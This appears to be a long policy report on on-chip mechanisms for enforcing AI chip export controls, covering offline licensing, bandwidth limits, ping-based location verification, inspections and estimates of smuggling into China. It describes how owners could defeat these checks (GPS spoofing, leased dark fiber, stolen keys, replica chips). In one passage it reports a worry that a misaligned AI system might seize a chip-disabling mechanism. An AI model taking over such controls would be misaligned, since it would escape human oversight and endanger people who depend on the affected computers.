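Petrie worried most about attacks that someone could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips. A firmware flaw is the clearest example, because once someone finds it, anyone can use it on every chip running that version. The manufacturer can publish a fix, but an owner who wants to evade the licence will not install it. Petrie therefore wanted independent researchers to attack each version before release and proposed rewards for those who found flaws.

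The signing keys are another single point of failure. A thief or dishonest employee with the regulator's key could issue unlimited licences, and one with the manufacturer's key could approve firmware that did not enforce licences. Petrie's partial remedy was to require signatures on each licence from all of several regulators, or from a set fraction of them, such as two-thirds. Owners might also hoard licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them, so he suggested that the regulator ask for proof that old licences had been used.

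An attacker with physical access to the chip could also, for example, tamper with the meter or with the circuit that halts the chip. Petrie accepted that a firmware update could not prevent such attacks. He expected them to require expensive equipment or delicate changes to each chip, and to be unreliable across the thousands of chips that a large training run needs. That is plausible for a small smuggling ring, but less so for a state or a large company, which could spread the cost of developing a method over all its chips.

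CNAS dealt with this by matching the security to the destination. Early firmware licenses could serve as an extra precaution for exports to places with a high risk of diversion that BIS was going to approve anyway. Chips designed to reveal tampering would suit countries where inspectors could visit occasionally. Only fully tamper-proof chips would make inspections largely unnecessary. By that standard, Petrie's first version might have been good enough for a data center in a cooperative country but not for direct sales to China.

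### The fixed set

RAND's second mechanism would let a chip run indefinitely but limit its connections to other chips. BIS had sketched this idea in its request as a sealed group of up to 256 chips. CNAS later called it "bandwidth bottlenecking" and described two ways to do it. Each chip could keep a list of approved chips and block or slow connections from any others. Or the chips could count the devices on their high-speed network and slow down if there were too many.

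The limit works because the chips in a training run have to share their results constantly. For a model with 100 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, a full set of adjustments comes to 200 gigabytes. Sending it takes a third of a second at 600 gigabytes a second, the link speed in the original export rule, but more than three minutes at 1 gigabyte a second, BIS's suggested limit for traffic leaving the group. The chips would have to wait that long for each exchange.

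At the rate used above, a buyer confined to one group of 256 chips would need about three years to perform the 10^25 operations that 10,000 chips perform in a month. The buyer could still run finished models, train small ones and do much scientific work.

A fixed set has practical advantages over offline licensing. The owner files no applications, the chip needs no renewals, and no regulator can stop it by withholding a licence. Smugglers would gain less from each purchase, since a stolen set would stay small. But a stolen set would keep working for as long as the hardware lasted, and a buyer with many sets could serve a model to a very large number of users, whereas an expired licence would end all of these uses.

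How well a fixed set works also depends on how developers train their models. Sastry and colleagues warned that new methods might need much less communication, which would let a developer spread one run across many sites. A speed limit that prevented large-scale training in 2024 could then be too high to prevent it. They also warned that a strict limit might disrupt harmless work, and left the right speed to further research. CNAS wanted exporters to be able to update the limit after sale. This would help the limit keep up with new training methods, but it would also require trusted updates, which a fixed set otherwise avoids.

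### Selling safer chips to more buyers

Chip companies had little reason to pay for hardware security features unless the features brought them sales. Building on BIS's offer of an exemption, CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department promise companies future access to foreign markets if they built specified security features into their chips. For instance, the department could promise to relax its presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China, or not to extend controls to new countries. The promise would cost the government nothing, and CNAS expected it to attract companies because the controls had cost them so much revenue. Petrie made the same argument for offline licensing.

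A December 2024 CNAS paper by Fist, Burga and Chilukuri gave a more cautious example. BIS presumed approval for sales of AI chips to countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. CNAS suggested keeping that presumption for chips that could verify their location and switching to a presumption of denial for chips that could not, so companies that added location verification would be protecting a market they already had.

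By 2025 the offer had narrowed further. An exception in that January's rules let a company in many countries import up to 1,700 H100s a year, or their equivalent, without a licence. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga proposed cutting this limit to 200 for less trusted countries and keeping the higher limit only for chips with certified security features. At the prices he used, a company's allowance of chips without those features would have fallen from $42.5 million to $5 million. He ruled out using the approach to sell to China or Russia because a determined state might defeat any mechanism.

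The idea began as a way to reopen some sales, possibly even in China, and became a reason to tighten the rules on chips without security features. This change lowered the risk if the mechanism failed. Under Burga's plan, buyers could still import no more chips than the existing rules allowed, whereas CNAS's January 2024 suggestion would have left Chinese customers with advanced chips and no working restriction.

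Burga found a precedent in a 2016 BIS rule that exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. The large American cloud companies now sell services that meet the standard. The comparison supports his claim that BIS has the legal power and that companies respond to such incentives. It is less helpful on security, because a company that encrypts its own data wants the encryption to hold, while the buyer of a restricted chip may want the restriction to fail.

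He also explained that BIS rarely makes such offers because it would have to write requirements for technology that did not yet exist and then test whether products met them, with too little money and too few staff. He proposed that BIS state the security goals and leave the companies to prove that their chips met them.

### Abuse, sabotage and lost customers

A government that can switch off chips abroad has a new kind of power over other countries' economies, and it might use that power for reasons unrelated to smuggling or safety. Sastry and colleagues took the risk of misuse seriously, warning that central control over computing could help a government suppress dissent and that a powerful company might influence the regulator to hold back its rivals. They proposed excluding consumer hardware, setting legal limits on how officials could use the controls, and periodically reviewing which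 chips still needed them. Even with these safeguards, they thought remote enforcement might be justified only where the expected harm from AI was extremely high.

CNAS replied that offline licensing does not imply a power to shut chips down at will, and that it did not advocate one. Offline licensing does differ somewhat from such a power, because an owner knows how much of a licence remains and no official can cancel it halfway through. But a regulator can still stop a chip once its licence expires by declining to renew it, and the shorter the licence, the less the two powers differ in practice. CNAS also suggested that several governments and companies might have to agree before a licence is created. This would do more to restrain a single government, but it would also let each party obstruct the others.

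Sastry and colleagues also worried that criminals, hostile states or even a misaligned AI system might take over a mechanism that disables chips and use it to cause large financial losses or endanger people who depend on the computers. An offline design is less exposed to this than a remote switch, because the chip does not accept outside commands. An attacker would have to interrupt the supply of licences or corrupt the firmware. The danger grows as more of the world's chips depend on the same regulator and the same manufacturer's updates.

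CNAS argued that licensing could improve security in one way: the regulator could require owners to install security fixes before it renewed their licences. It also denied that on-chip governance needs secret monitoring or "back doors". In the designs it preferred, the chip's user makes a claim about the chip's work, such as the amount of computing in a training run, and protected hardware lets an outsider check the claim without seeing the data. This is a good answer to the charge of spying, but it does not settle who controls the chip, because a licence that reveals nothing about the user's data can still expire.

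Foreign customers might prefer chips that never expire. Companies would also pay for development, and a badly designed mechanism could slow the chip or interrupt its work. CNAS replied that sales would suffer more without the mechanisms, because BIS would keep extending its broad controls to more countries if smuggling continued. Burga opposed making every mechanism compulsory at once, because manufacturers might have to install features that were not ready for the market. These replies depend on what BIS would otherwise do. A buyer may well accept a licensed chip if their country faces a ban, but has no reason to if they can get an unrestricted one. BIS had asked about demand in 2023 because nobody knew the answer, and the 2024 proposals offered incentives but no evidence from customers.

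By the end of 2024 CNAS had reordered its priorities. Its January summary had featured operating licences and verification of how people used the chips. In December it put smuggling into China first among the problems that hardware could help with, and urged policymakers to begin with location verification, which it considered ready to implement, while research continued on mechanisms for higher-stakes uses. CNAS also proposed combining licensing with location verification by having a regulator check where a chip was before renewing its licence. This would make it much harder for a front company to obtain licences for chips that had already left for China. Representative Bill Foster planned a similar bill in 2025 to keep unlicensed chips from running at all, but the leading proposals by then would only have required chips to help show where they were.

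## Locating a chip by timing its signals (2024 to 2026)

A regulator who wants to check a chip's location before renewing its licence needs evidence that the owner can't fake. In April 2024, the same month as Petrie's licensing design, Brass and Aarne proposed a way to get such evidence in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They thought chip companies could add ping-based location verification to existing chips through software alone, and that setting it up and maintaining it for several years would probably cost less than $1 million.

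Brass and Aarne left much of the hard problem of finding a chip anywhere in the world to later research. Showing that a chip is not in a forbidden country is easier, and they thought this ability was probably worth adding as soon as possible. Export-control enforcement mostly needs the easier version, so the method suited it better than treaties from the start. BIS wants to know, for example, whether a chip sold to Malaysia has ended up in China. A treaty would also have to account for chips inside China. Trusted servers on Chinese soil would help with that, but IAPS warned that the Chinese military could gain access to them.

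### From a delay to a distance

The location check uses a landmark server, which is a trusted server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number and records how long the chip takes to sign and return it. The server can do all the timing itself, so the owner gains nothing by changing the chip's clock.

Most AI chips cannot run such an exchange over the internet by themselves. A technical outline with no named author, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips* and informed by interviews with seven professors, proposes using the ordinary processor in the same computer to do this. That processor may relay messages the AI chip has signed but must not be able to sign messages itself.

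No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. The signal has to go out and back, which gives

maximum distance = speed × round-trip time / 2.

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fiber. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel from a server to a chip and back, the chip is within 1,500 km of the server, or within about 1,000 km if the signal went through fiber.

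Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal would need more than 17 milliseconds to get there and back, and in fiber it would need 26. A genuine reply that reaches a Singapore server in 10 milliseconds therefore rules Shenzhen out. The chip could still be outside Singapore, since Kuala Lumpur is only about 300 km away, and the timing does not show who is using the chip.

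Using the speed of light in a vacuum is safer than using the speed in fiber, because radio and laser links can beat fiber, but it clears fewer of the chips that are where their owners say they are. IAPS gave the example of a chip in central Tokyo whose nearest landmark server is in Osaka. With a measured one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds, the fiber speed puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka, which excludes China. The vacuum speed gives 1,400 km, which doesn't exclude Shanghai, about 1,360 km from Osaka. An honest Tokyo company would therefore remain under suspicion under the vacuum limit until someone installed a closer server. From some trials with real delay data, Brass and Aarne guessed that the vacuum limit might fail to clear chips in more than half of cases.

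### Why satellite positioning is easier to falsify

Satellite positioning is far more precise than delay-based methods, with IAPS putting the error at roughly 3 to 100 meters for GPS and 10 to 1,000 km for delay-based methods. But a GPS receiver calculates its position from public, unencrypted signals and then reports the result, so an owner can feed it false signals. One research team did this with about $200 of equipment. Another, from the University of Texas, steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* reported that thieves stealing data center equipment were also falsifying GPS signals.

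GPS also works badly inside data centers, where walls and metal block the signals. Militaries have encrypted versions, but chip companies generally cannot use them. Methods that infer a location from internet addresses or nearby phone masts can also be fooled, because a chip's owner can route traffic through another country or imitate a mast.

To fake a chip's location under ping-based verification, the owner has to get a correctly signed reply to the server in time, not just submit a false report. If the chip determines its own location, the server has to prove its identity too. Otherwise, as Scott Best of the chip company Rambus explained in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an owner could set up imitation servers inside a private data center and make the chip calculate that it was only a few milliseconds from a real one.

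### What a slow reply means

An owner can easily delay a reply by holding the message or sending it on a detour, which makes the chip look farther away. Making it look nearer would require the reply to arrive sooner than physics allows, and the chip cannot prepare its answer early because it does not know the random number in advance. Adding delay therefore only removes evidence that could have shown the chip was in a permitted location.

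Replies can also be slow without any tampering, because internet traffic follows commercial agreements and available cables, not straight lines. IAPS found that an average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far away. In its second example, a company resells the Tokyo chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The one-way time to Osaka rises to 24.24 milliseconds, so the chip could be up to 4,848 km away. That range includes China but also almost anywhere else in East Asia, and the chip could even still be in Tokyo with a bad connection. A slow reply is a reason to investigate, but it would be weak evidence in court.

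Repeating the test helps honest owners, because one fast reply is enough to clear a chip. The unsigned outline suggests taking about 20 measurements in a row, keeping only the fastest, and flagging a chip only if suspicious readings persist for hours or days. Investigators could then look at the route the traffic took and ask the internet provider about it. Repetition does not help a smuggler if the test uses a true speed-of-light limit, because a chip in Shenzhen can never reply fast enough to pass.

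This protection weakens when the verifier tries to be more precise. Many systems assume normal congestion and convert delays into shorter, more realistic distances. The unsigned outline recommends a version in which landmark servers time one another and fit a curve that holds for about 95% of their measurements. An owner could make a chip seem closer than it is to such a system by leasing dark fiber, which is unused cable capacity without the usual traffic and detours. IAPS estimated that a private line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month.

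Systems that combine measurements from several servers into a single location estimate have another weakness: attackers can shift the estimate just by adding delays. In one experiment that IAPS cited, attackers moved a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 km this way, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. An export-control check can avoid this by testing only whether the delays rule out the forbidden country.

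The time limit can also create room for cheating. In *5G CATS*, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) considered a system that stops a chip when it misses the limit. Such a system can't wait for an unusually fast reply, so its limit has to accept nearly all honest replies. Every millisecond between the fastest honest reply and the limit lets an attacker hide about 100 km of fiber. In their simulation of ordinary 5G, the gap was 39.28 milliseconds, enough to hide more than 3,900 km. They reduced it to 2.60 milliseconds, or about 260 km, with a radio inside the chip's package and a special low-delay mobile cell at the data center. That would require new chips and a private cell at every approved site, and they simulated only one device per cell.

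At least one test has used real hardware. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a trial on a rented GPU in which a check based on speed-of-light limits ruled out 9 of 11 false locations and accepted the true one. One of the 169 probes that responded gave a physically impossible result because its registered location was wrong, and the method discarded it. The trial supports the method's geometry, but it is weaker evidence of how the method would perform against an owner trying to deceive the servers.

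### Sparse servers and nearby borders

A fast reply rules out forbidden territory only if the nearest such territory is farther from the server than the signal could have travelled. If the territory is 2,000 km from the server, any reply under 13 milliseconds shows that the chip is outside it, even assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. At 200 km, the chip has to reply within 1.3 milliseconds, or 2 milliseconds if the verifier assumes the signal travels through fiber. Network equipment and the signing itself can easily take that long. Singapore is therefore fairly easy to check, while Taiwan and South Korea are much harder.

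IAPS thought several servers would be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia would need about one for each major city or subregion. Brass and Aarne expected several dozen servers at most in total, and very tentatively estimated that each would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run.

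Finding a chip's actual location takes a denser network. The unsigned outline cites research that was accurate to within 100 km in Europe with 80 servers, and similarly accurate in the United States with 450. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) puts the number of servers needed for good accuracy worldwide at fewer than 500. For data centers near the border of a forbidden country, the outline suggests extra servers or newer satellite signals that receivers can authenticate, such as those from Europe's Galileo system. To use the satellite signals, the owner would have to install an antenna.

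If the verifier uses a true speed-of-light limit, having too few servers will mostly cause false alarms. It helps smugglers less, because a distant server cannot make a chip in China look closer than it is. But checking false alarms would strain an agency with as few investigators as BIS, and a large number of them could hide the real cases.

Hostile servers are more dangerous than missing ones. IAPS cited research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the servers shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that tolerates some dishonest servers. An anti-smuggling network can also keep its servers in friendly countries, but a network verifying a treaty that covers Chinese data centers would mostly lack that option.

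### Comparing pings with inspections and inventories

By 2026 researchers were asking whether pings were better than sending someone to look. *Tracking AI Chips*, a study by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared the options. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they reviewed five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, methods based on network connections, and pings.

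CSET assessed whether each method of locating a chip was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The rest fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. CSET recommended that BIS initially let companies use any method that qualified.

The CSET team then compared the two methods that had passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and calculating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This is a strong result within the model, but the scenarios were combinations of assumptions, so their number does not show how strong the evidence is. Nobody has good data on how many chips smugglers divert or how hard they would work to defeat the checks. Feldgoise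 himself said that pings had serious limitations, and he recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads.

IAPS returned to the subject in August 2026 with *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a guide to methods that the government or companies could introduce within about a year. The guide rates each method on how hard it would be to evade. These ratings are judgments rather than test results.

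| Method | Avellar and Grunewald's rating | Meets CSET's four criteria | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Not one of its categories | Forged papers and hidden owners |
| Physical inspection | High | Yes | Cost, labor and staged visits |
| Video inspection | Medium | No | Faked footage |
| Calling in randomly chosen chips | High | No (mail-in inspection) | Swapped serial numbers or replica chips |
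| Inventory management tools | Not rated | No | The owner may control the software |
| GPS | Not rated | No | False signals and poor reception indoors |
| Ping-based verification | High | Yes | No view of chips in transit or storage |

Inspectors who check chips in person can be fooled. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server company Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men had already sent the real servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works, and note that inspectors could request a cryptographic signature from a powered-on chip. The inspection would then rely on the same keys as a ping.

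The two studies disagree about mail-in checks. Under Avellar and Grunewald's plan, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to an American embassy, consulate or trade office. They argue that this would be a small burden, because data centers already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 A100s and H100s, about 0.45% needed replacing each year. They also treat meeting the short deadline as evidence that the chip was already in the country. However, CSET's doubts about security seem reasonable, because a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes only a few hours and a smuggler might bring a single chip back in time.

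Video has become less trustworthy because AI systems can now generate convincing live footage. An auditor can ask staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest encrypted streams and cameras that sign their recordings. Inventory software helps owners keep track of their equipment, but it is weak against anyone trying to hide chips. Rajaraman and colleagues make this criticism of Nvidia's optional fleet-management service, because the operator installs the reporting software and can disable or remove it.

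Avellar and Grunewald's high rating for pings looks generous. They reserve it for methods that are hard for every kind of opponent to evade, including state-linked companies, but acknowledge that private fiber or a compromised server could defeat the check. They argue more convincingly for combining methods, with pings running continuously and a suspicious result leading to a video check or a visit. BIS, exporters or accredited private auditors could do this work, though no system exists yet to accredit such auditors.

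Estimates of the cost have risen. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at under $1 million and the servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They attribute the server figure to the 2024 report, but that report estimated less than $1 million for the whole system over several years. Even the higher figure is small compared with a chip company's profits. Neither estimate covers the cost of investigating the leads.

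It is also uncertain how soon companies could introduce the system. Avellar and Grunewald say about a year, and note that a rudimentary version has already worked on H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of methods for treaty verification, rates ping-based tracking as highly feasible but relatively imprecise, and gives a timeline of two to four years.

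### Chips that do not answer

The simplest way to avoid a ping is to disconnect the chip. Brass and Aarne considered silence suspicious in itself, particularly from a chip that had responded before. But chips also go silent when they break or their owners store them. At the replacement rate given above, hardware faults alone would silence about 450 chips a year in a fleet of 100,000.

A chip's silence is therefore much more informative if the regulator already knows who owns the chip and where it should be. Brass and Aarne recommended a central register, citing Shavit and Baker, who had proposed one for checking compliance with rules on AI training. The unsigned outline adds a duty to report when a chip is resold or taken out of service. An owner whose chips were silent without explanation could then expect a visit, and BIS could refuse to allow further sales to that owner. These consequences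 would matter more to a reseller in Malaysia that hoped to stay in business than to a Chinese company that already had its chips.

Pings also can't locate chips until someone installs and connects them, so a smuggler can divert a shipment on the way without triggering an alert. The missing chips become noticeable only when they fail to report from their destination. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered risky.

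### Stolen keys and chip fingerprints

A ping shows how far away the signing key is, so it is only as trustworthy as the chip's protection against key theft. James Petrie told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the chip and very difficult to remove, though he accepted that this might not stop a motivated attacker.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposed identifying chips without a key. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model. The program makes parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed forms a pattern that depends on the chip. The server can request a different pattern each time, so old answers can't be reused. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200s, the program identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time from the better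 of two runs.

For now, ping-based verification depends on keys. The fingerprint takes about 2.9 seconds to compute, which is a serious problem for a method based on milliseconds. If an owner ran the program 1% faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would hide about 2,900 km of fiber, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognize the general danger. They also say researchers still need to test whether the patterns stay stable as chips age, move and change temperature, and whether an attacker could simulate them.

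### Privacy and new security risks

Nvidia's customers may not want their chips to answer messages from a server run for a foreign government. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025), a government relations strategist, argued that tracking could expose chips to manipulation and attack and reveal the locations of sensitive sites. Hoefer also expected honest companies to bear most of the cost while experienced smugglers found ways around the system.

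Some of these criticisms apply better to other designs. Hoefer objected to GPS parts and location beacons, which a ping does not need, and suggested that owners could easily send pings through proxy networks. A proxy usually adds delay, which makes it harder to confirm that the chip is in a permitted location. Burga told AI Frontiers that the check reveals only roughly where the chip is, and nothing about the customer's data or work. He also distinguished the check from geofencing, in which a chip stops working outside an approved area. In Semiconductor Engineering, he said that verification, unlike a remote shutdown function, "doesn't really add a new attack surface".

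That last claim is slightly overstated. According to the unsigned outline, firewalls usually block outside pings, so owners would have to change their network settings to let the landmark servers in. The chip would also need new software, which could have flaws. A well-designed system could keep these risks small, for instance by accepting messages only from servers that prove their identity. The register might be more sensitive than the pings, because it would list owners and addresses that a delay measurement cannot reveal.

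### Chips that never move

A Chinese company can use a chip without smuggling it by renting computing time from a data center in Malaysia, where every ping will correctly show that the chip is outside China. Hoefer raised a similar case, in which a chip in Singapore might serve an American company's regional customers or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The unsigned outline excludes such use from its scope.

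A chip's location doesn't show who is using it through the cloud, and more servers or better keys won't change that. The problem is also partly a gap in the law. According to Avellar and Grunewald, as of July 2026 the export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud, although BIS could restrict it as a condition of a chip export licence. If the rules did limit cloud access, auditors could use billing records, the number of chips and how heavily they were used to estimate how much computing each customer received. Customers could still hide a large project by splitting it among several providers, so the providers would have to share information.

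In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed more directly at the data centers. The rule restricted sales of AI chips to third-party data centers in countries under American arms embargoes and required licences for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Later that month, CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that Nvidia was expanding its own restrictions on foreign sales.

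## What was known about chip smuggling (2023 to 2026)

The usefulness of location checks for export-control enforcement depends on how many chips are smuggled into China. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that the year's total would be in the hundreds, or plausibly the low thousands. IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, a longer study from earlier that month, also described smuggling as limited but likely to grow. Most smugglers seemed to be independent entrepreneurs without state backing. IAPS expected that to change as more powerful AI made chips more valuable to China's government, companies and armed forces. If an organized effort began, IAPS saw an even chance that more than 12,500 chips would reach China in 2024.

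Much larger numbers were already circulating in June 2023, when CNAS's *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* cited reporting that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were in China. Smugglers had not necessarily brought them in, because most of the early reports concerned Nvidia's A100, which Chinese companies could have stockpiled before the October 2022 controls. Large-scale smuggling was therefore still mostly a forecast when RAND and CNAS linked on-chip mechanisms to export controls in January 2024.

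That April, *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argued that evasion was probably more common than people suspected, that observers underestimated the variety of tactics, and that the risk grew when smugglers combined several. It proposed that the government certify the distributors who make the first sale and allow only approved logistics companies to carry the chips out of port. Those companies would report to BIS, and digital shipping documents would make fraud harder. These measures applied to sellers and carriers rather than to the chips.

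CSIS illustrated the financial incentive to smuggle chips with a hypothetical smuggler who sold H100s at three times the retail price and made $80,000 on each. At that rate, the smuggler would make $80 million on a thousand chips.

### The press investigations of 2024

Journalists found the larger trade that summer. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, collects their main findings. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that more than 70 distributors were advertising restricted chips online in China, and its reporters contacted 25 of them. In August the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips, and its reporter spoke to 11 vendors. One said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Another described an order of about 2,000 chips, worth $103 million.

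The Information reported a larger deal the same month, in which a broker sold a Chinese customer 2,400 H100s for $120 million. The order was so big that Nvidia sent staff to make sure the customer had installed the equipment properly. In September a Chinese start-up founder told the Financial Times that there were more than 100,000 H100s in China.

The sellers could talk fairly openly because selling these chips is legal inside China. Most of those interviewed said they worked with several distributors and used shell companies abroad. They also described simple disguises, such as labeling a shipment as tea or toys. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, but some reporters saw contracts or photographs of the goods, and several news organizations independently described the same kind of trade.

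Prices and delivery times also suggested that smuggling was not difficult. Smuggled chips generally cost little more than chips bought lawfully in the United States, and they arrived within weeks. If smuggling had been difficult, Chinese buyers would probably have paid closer to the tripled price in CSIS's example.

By September 2024, public information showed that Chinese vendors were offering restricted chips by the hundred and sometimes by the thousand. IAPS had proposed location verification that April. CNAS put smuggling first among the problems for hardware to solve in December, and DeepSeek's alleged use of restricted chips also became a political issue after September. Some officials knew more than the public did. The Commerce Department opened an investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, during 2024. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud in a separate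 case involving server transactions worth $390 million.

### How CNAS arrived at 140,000 chips

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (June 2025) gave the best-known estimate of chip smuggling in 2024. It had no shipping records to add up, so it used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity within a set range, calculates a total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is.

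CNAS modeled two routes. On the first, many small sellers buy chips through shell companies:

chips per year = number of vendors × chips per vendor per month × 12

CNAS started from the roughly 70 vendors that journalists had found and allowed for half or double that number, which gave a range of 38 to 150. It assumed that each vendor sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month. Values near the geometric mean of each range, 75 vendors and 130 chips, give about 117,000 chips a year. The full range runs from fewer than 8,000 to 1.8 million chips a year.

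Nearly all of that spread comes from the estimate of sales per vendor, which varies by a factor of almost 60, while the number of vendors varies by a factor of four. The news reports that CNAS collected implied average sales of only about 200 chips per vendor per year, the bottom of its range. At that rate, seventy vendors would sell 14,000 chips a year. CNAS went higher because reporters had also found single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, so a few big sellers might account for most of the trade. That inference is reasonable, but it means a handful of reported deals raised the estimate roughly tenfold.

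In the second route, smugglers set up real cloud companies in South or Southeast Asia, order chips in bulk, and send some of them on to China. CNAS assumed one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting between 40% and 99% of them. It gave a 75% chance that only the first route was in use, a 20% chance that both were, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong. The largest cases since then look more like the second route, so CNAS may have given it too little weight.

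The median estimate was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about 10% of the computing power for AI training that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual chip cards. Among sellers who stated their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Multiplying these averages by the number of listings gives 98,400, close to the 100,000 that CNAS reports. This total matches the model's estimate but gives it limited support, because only some sellers stated their stock and some listings were probably fake. CNAS treated the listings mainly as evidence that a market existed.

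The CNAS paper's wording is sometimes firmer than its model supports. One passage says the evidence "strongly suggests" that at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, but in the paper's simulation that total is only more likely than not. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who wrote the paper, also used the estimate to argue for location verification, which both had reasons to favor from their earlier work. But they described the result as an extrapolation and published their method, so readers can test other assumptions.

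The paper came out on June 11, about a month after the Chip Security Act was introduced. Its published figure of 140,000 therefore cannot be why the sponsors wrote the bill, though they could have read the journalism of 2024.

### Later estimates and what they share

Epoch AI published its own model in April 2026 and compared it with an estimate by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, which covers Chinese technology and policy. Some of these figures count chips, while others count H100-equivalents, the number of H100s needed to match the chips' computing power. The difference matters because smugglers had begun to move Nvidia's B200, which is newer and much faster than the H100.

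| Median estimate (90% range) | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, both years | | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

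A figure of "more than 450,000" for 2024 and 2025 could therefore be either Epoch AI's count of chips or ChinaTalk's measure of computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's total AI computing power at the end of 2025.

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's result for 2024. Epoch AI calculated its total in two ways. One method, based on resale inside China, uses CNAS's ranges for vendors and sales, and gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

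Epoch AI's other method starts from chips that allegedly left lawful supply chains. Epoch AI listed cases from indictments and news reports, reduced the total to allow for false claims and chips that never arrived, and then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. The scaling depends on a detection rate that nobody has measured. Epoch AI used a median of 25%, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, so each chip in a known case stands for four. At a rate of 10% it would stand for ten, and at 80% for little more than one. The report's main text gives 80% as the top of the range for the detection rate, but a note gives 60%.

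Epoch AI then blended the two results, giving more weight to the second method. It acknowledges that the blending itself raises the median and narrows the range, so the combined figure looks more precise than the evidence supports.

### Why known cases give only a minimum

The number of smuggled chips established in court is a minimum. The true total is probably much higher, because successful smugglers leave little for journalists or investigators to find. Public counts also omit cases that investigators have not yet disclosed. In the Super Micro case, BIS had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before prosecutors made their allegations public.

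Allegations provide a less reliable minimum than proven cases. The allegations on Epoch AI's list add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, a total that Epoch AI calls neither a ceiling nor a floor. Courts have not tested most of the claims, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the computing power on the list, and the rest comes to about 30,000 H100-equivalents.

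### The Super Micro case

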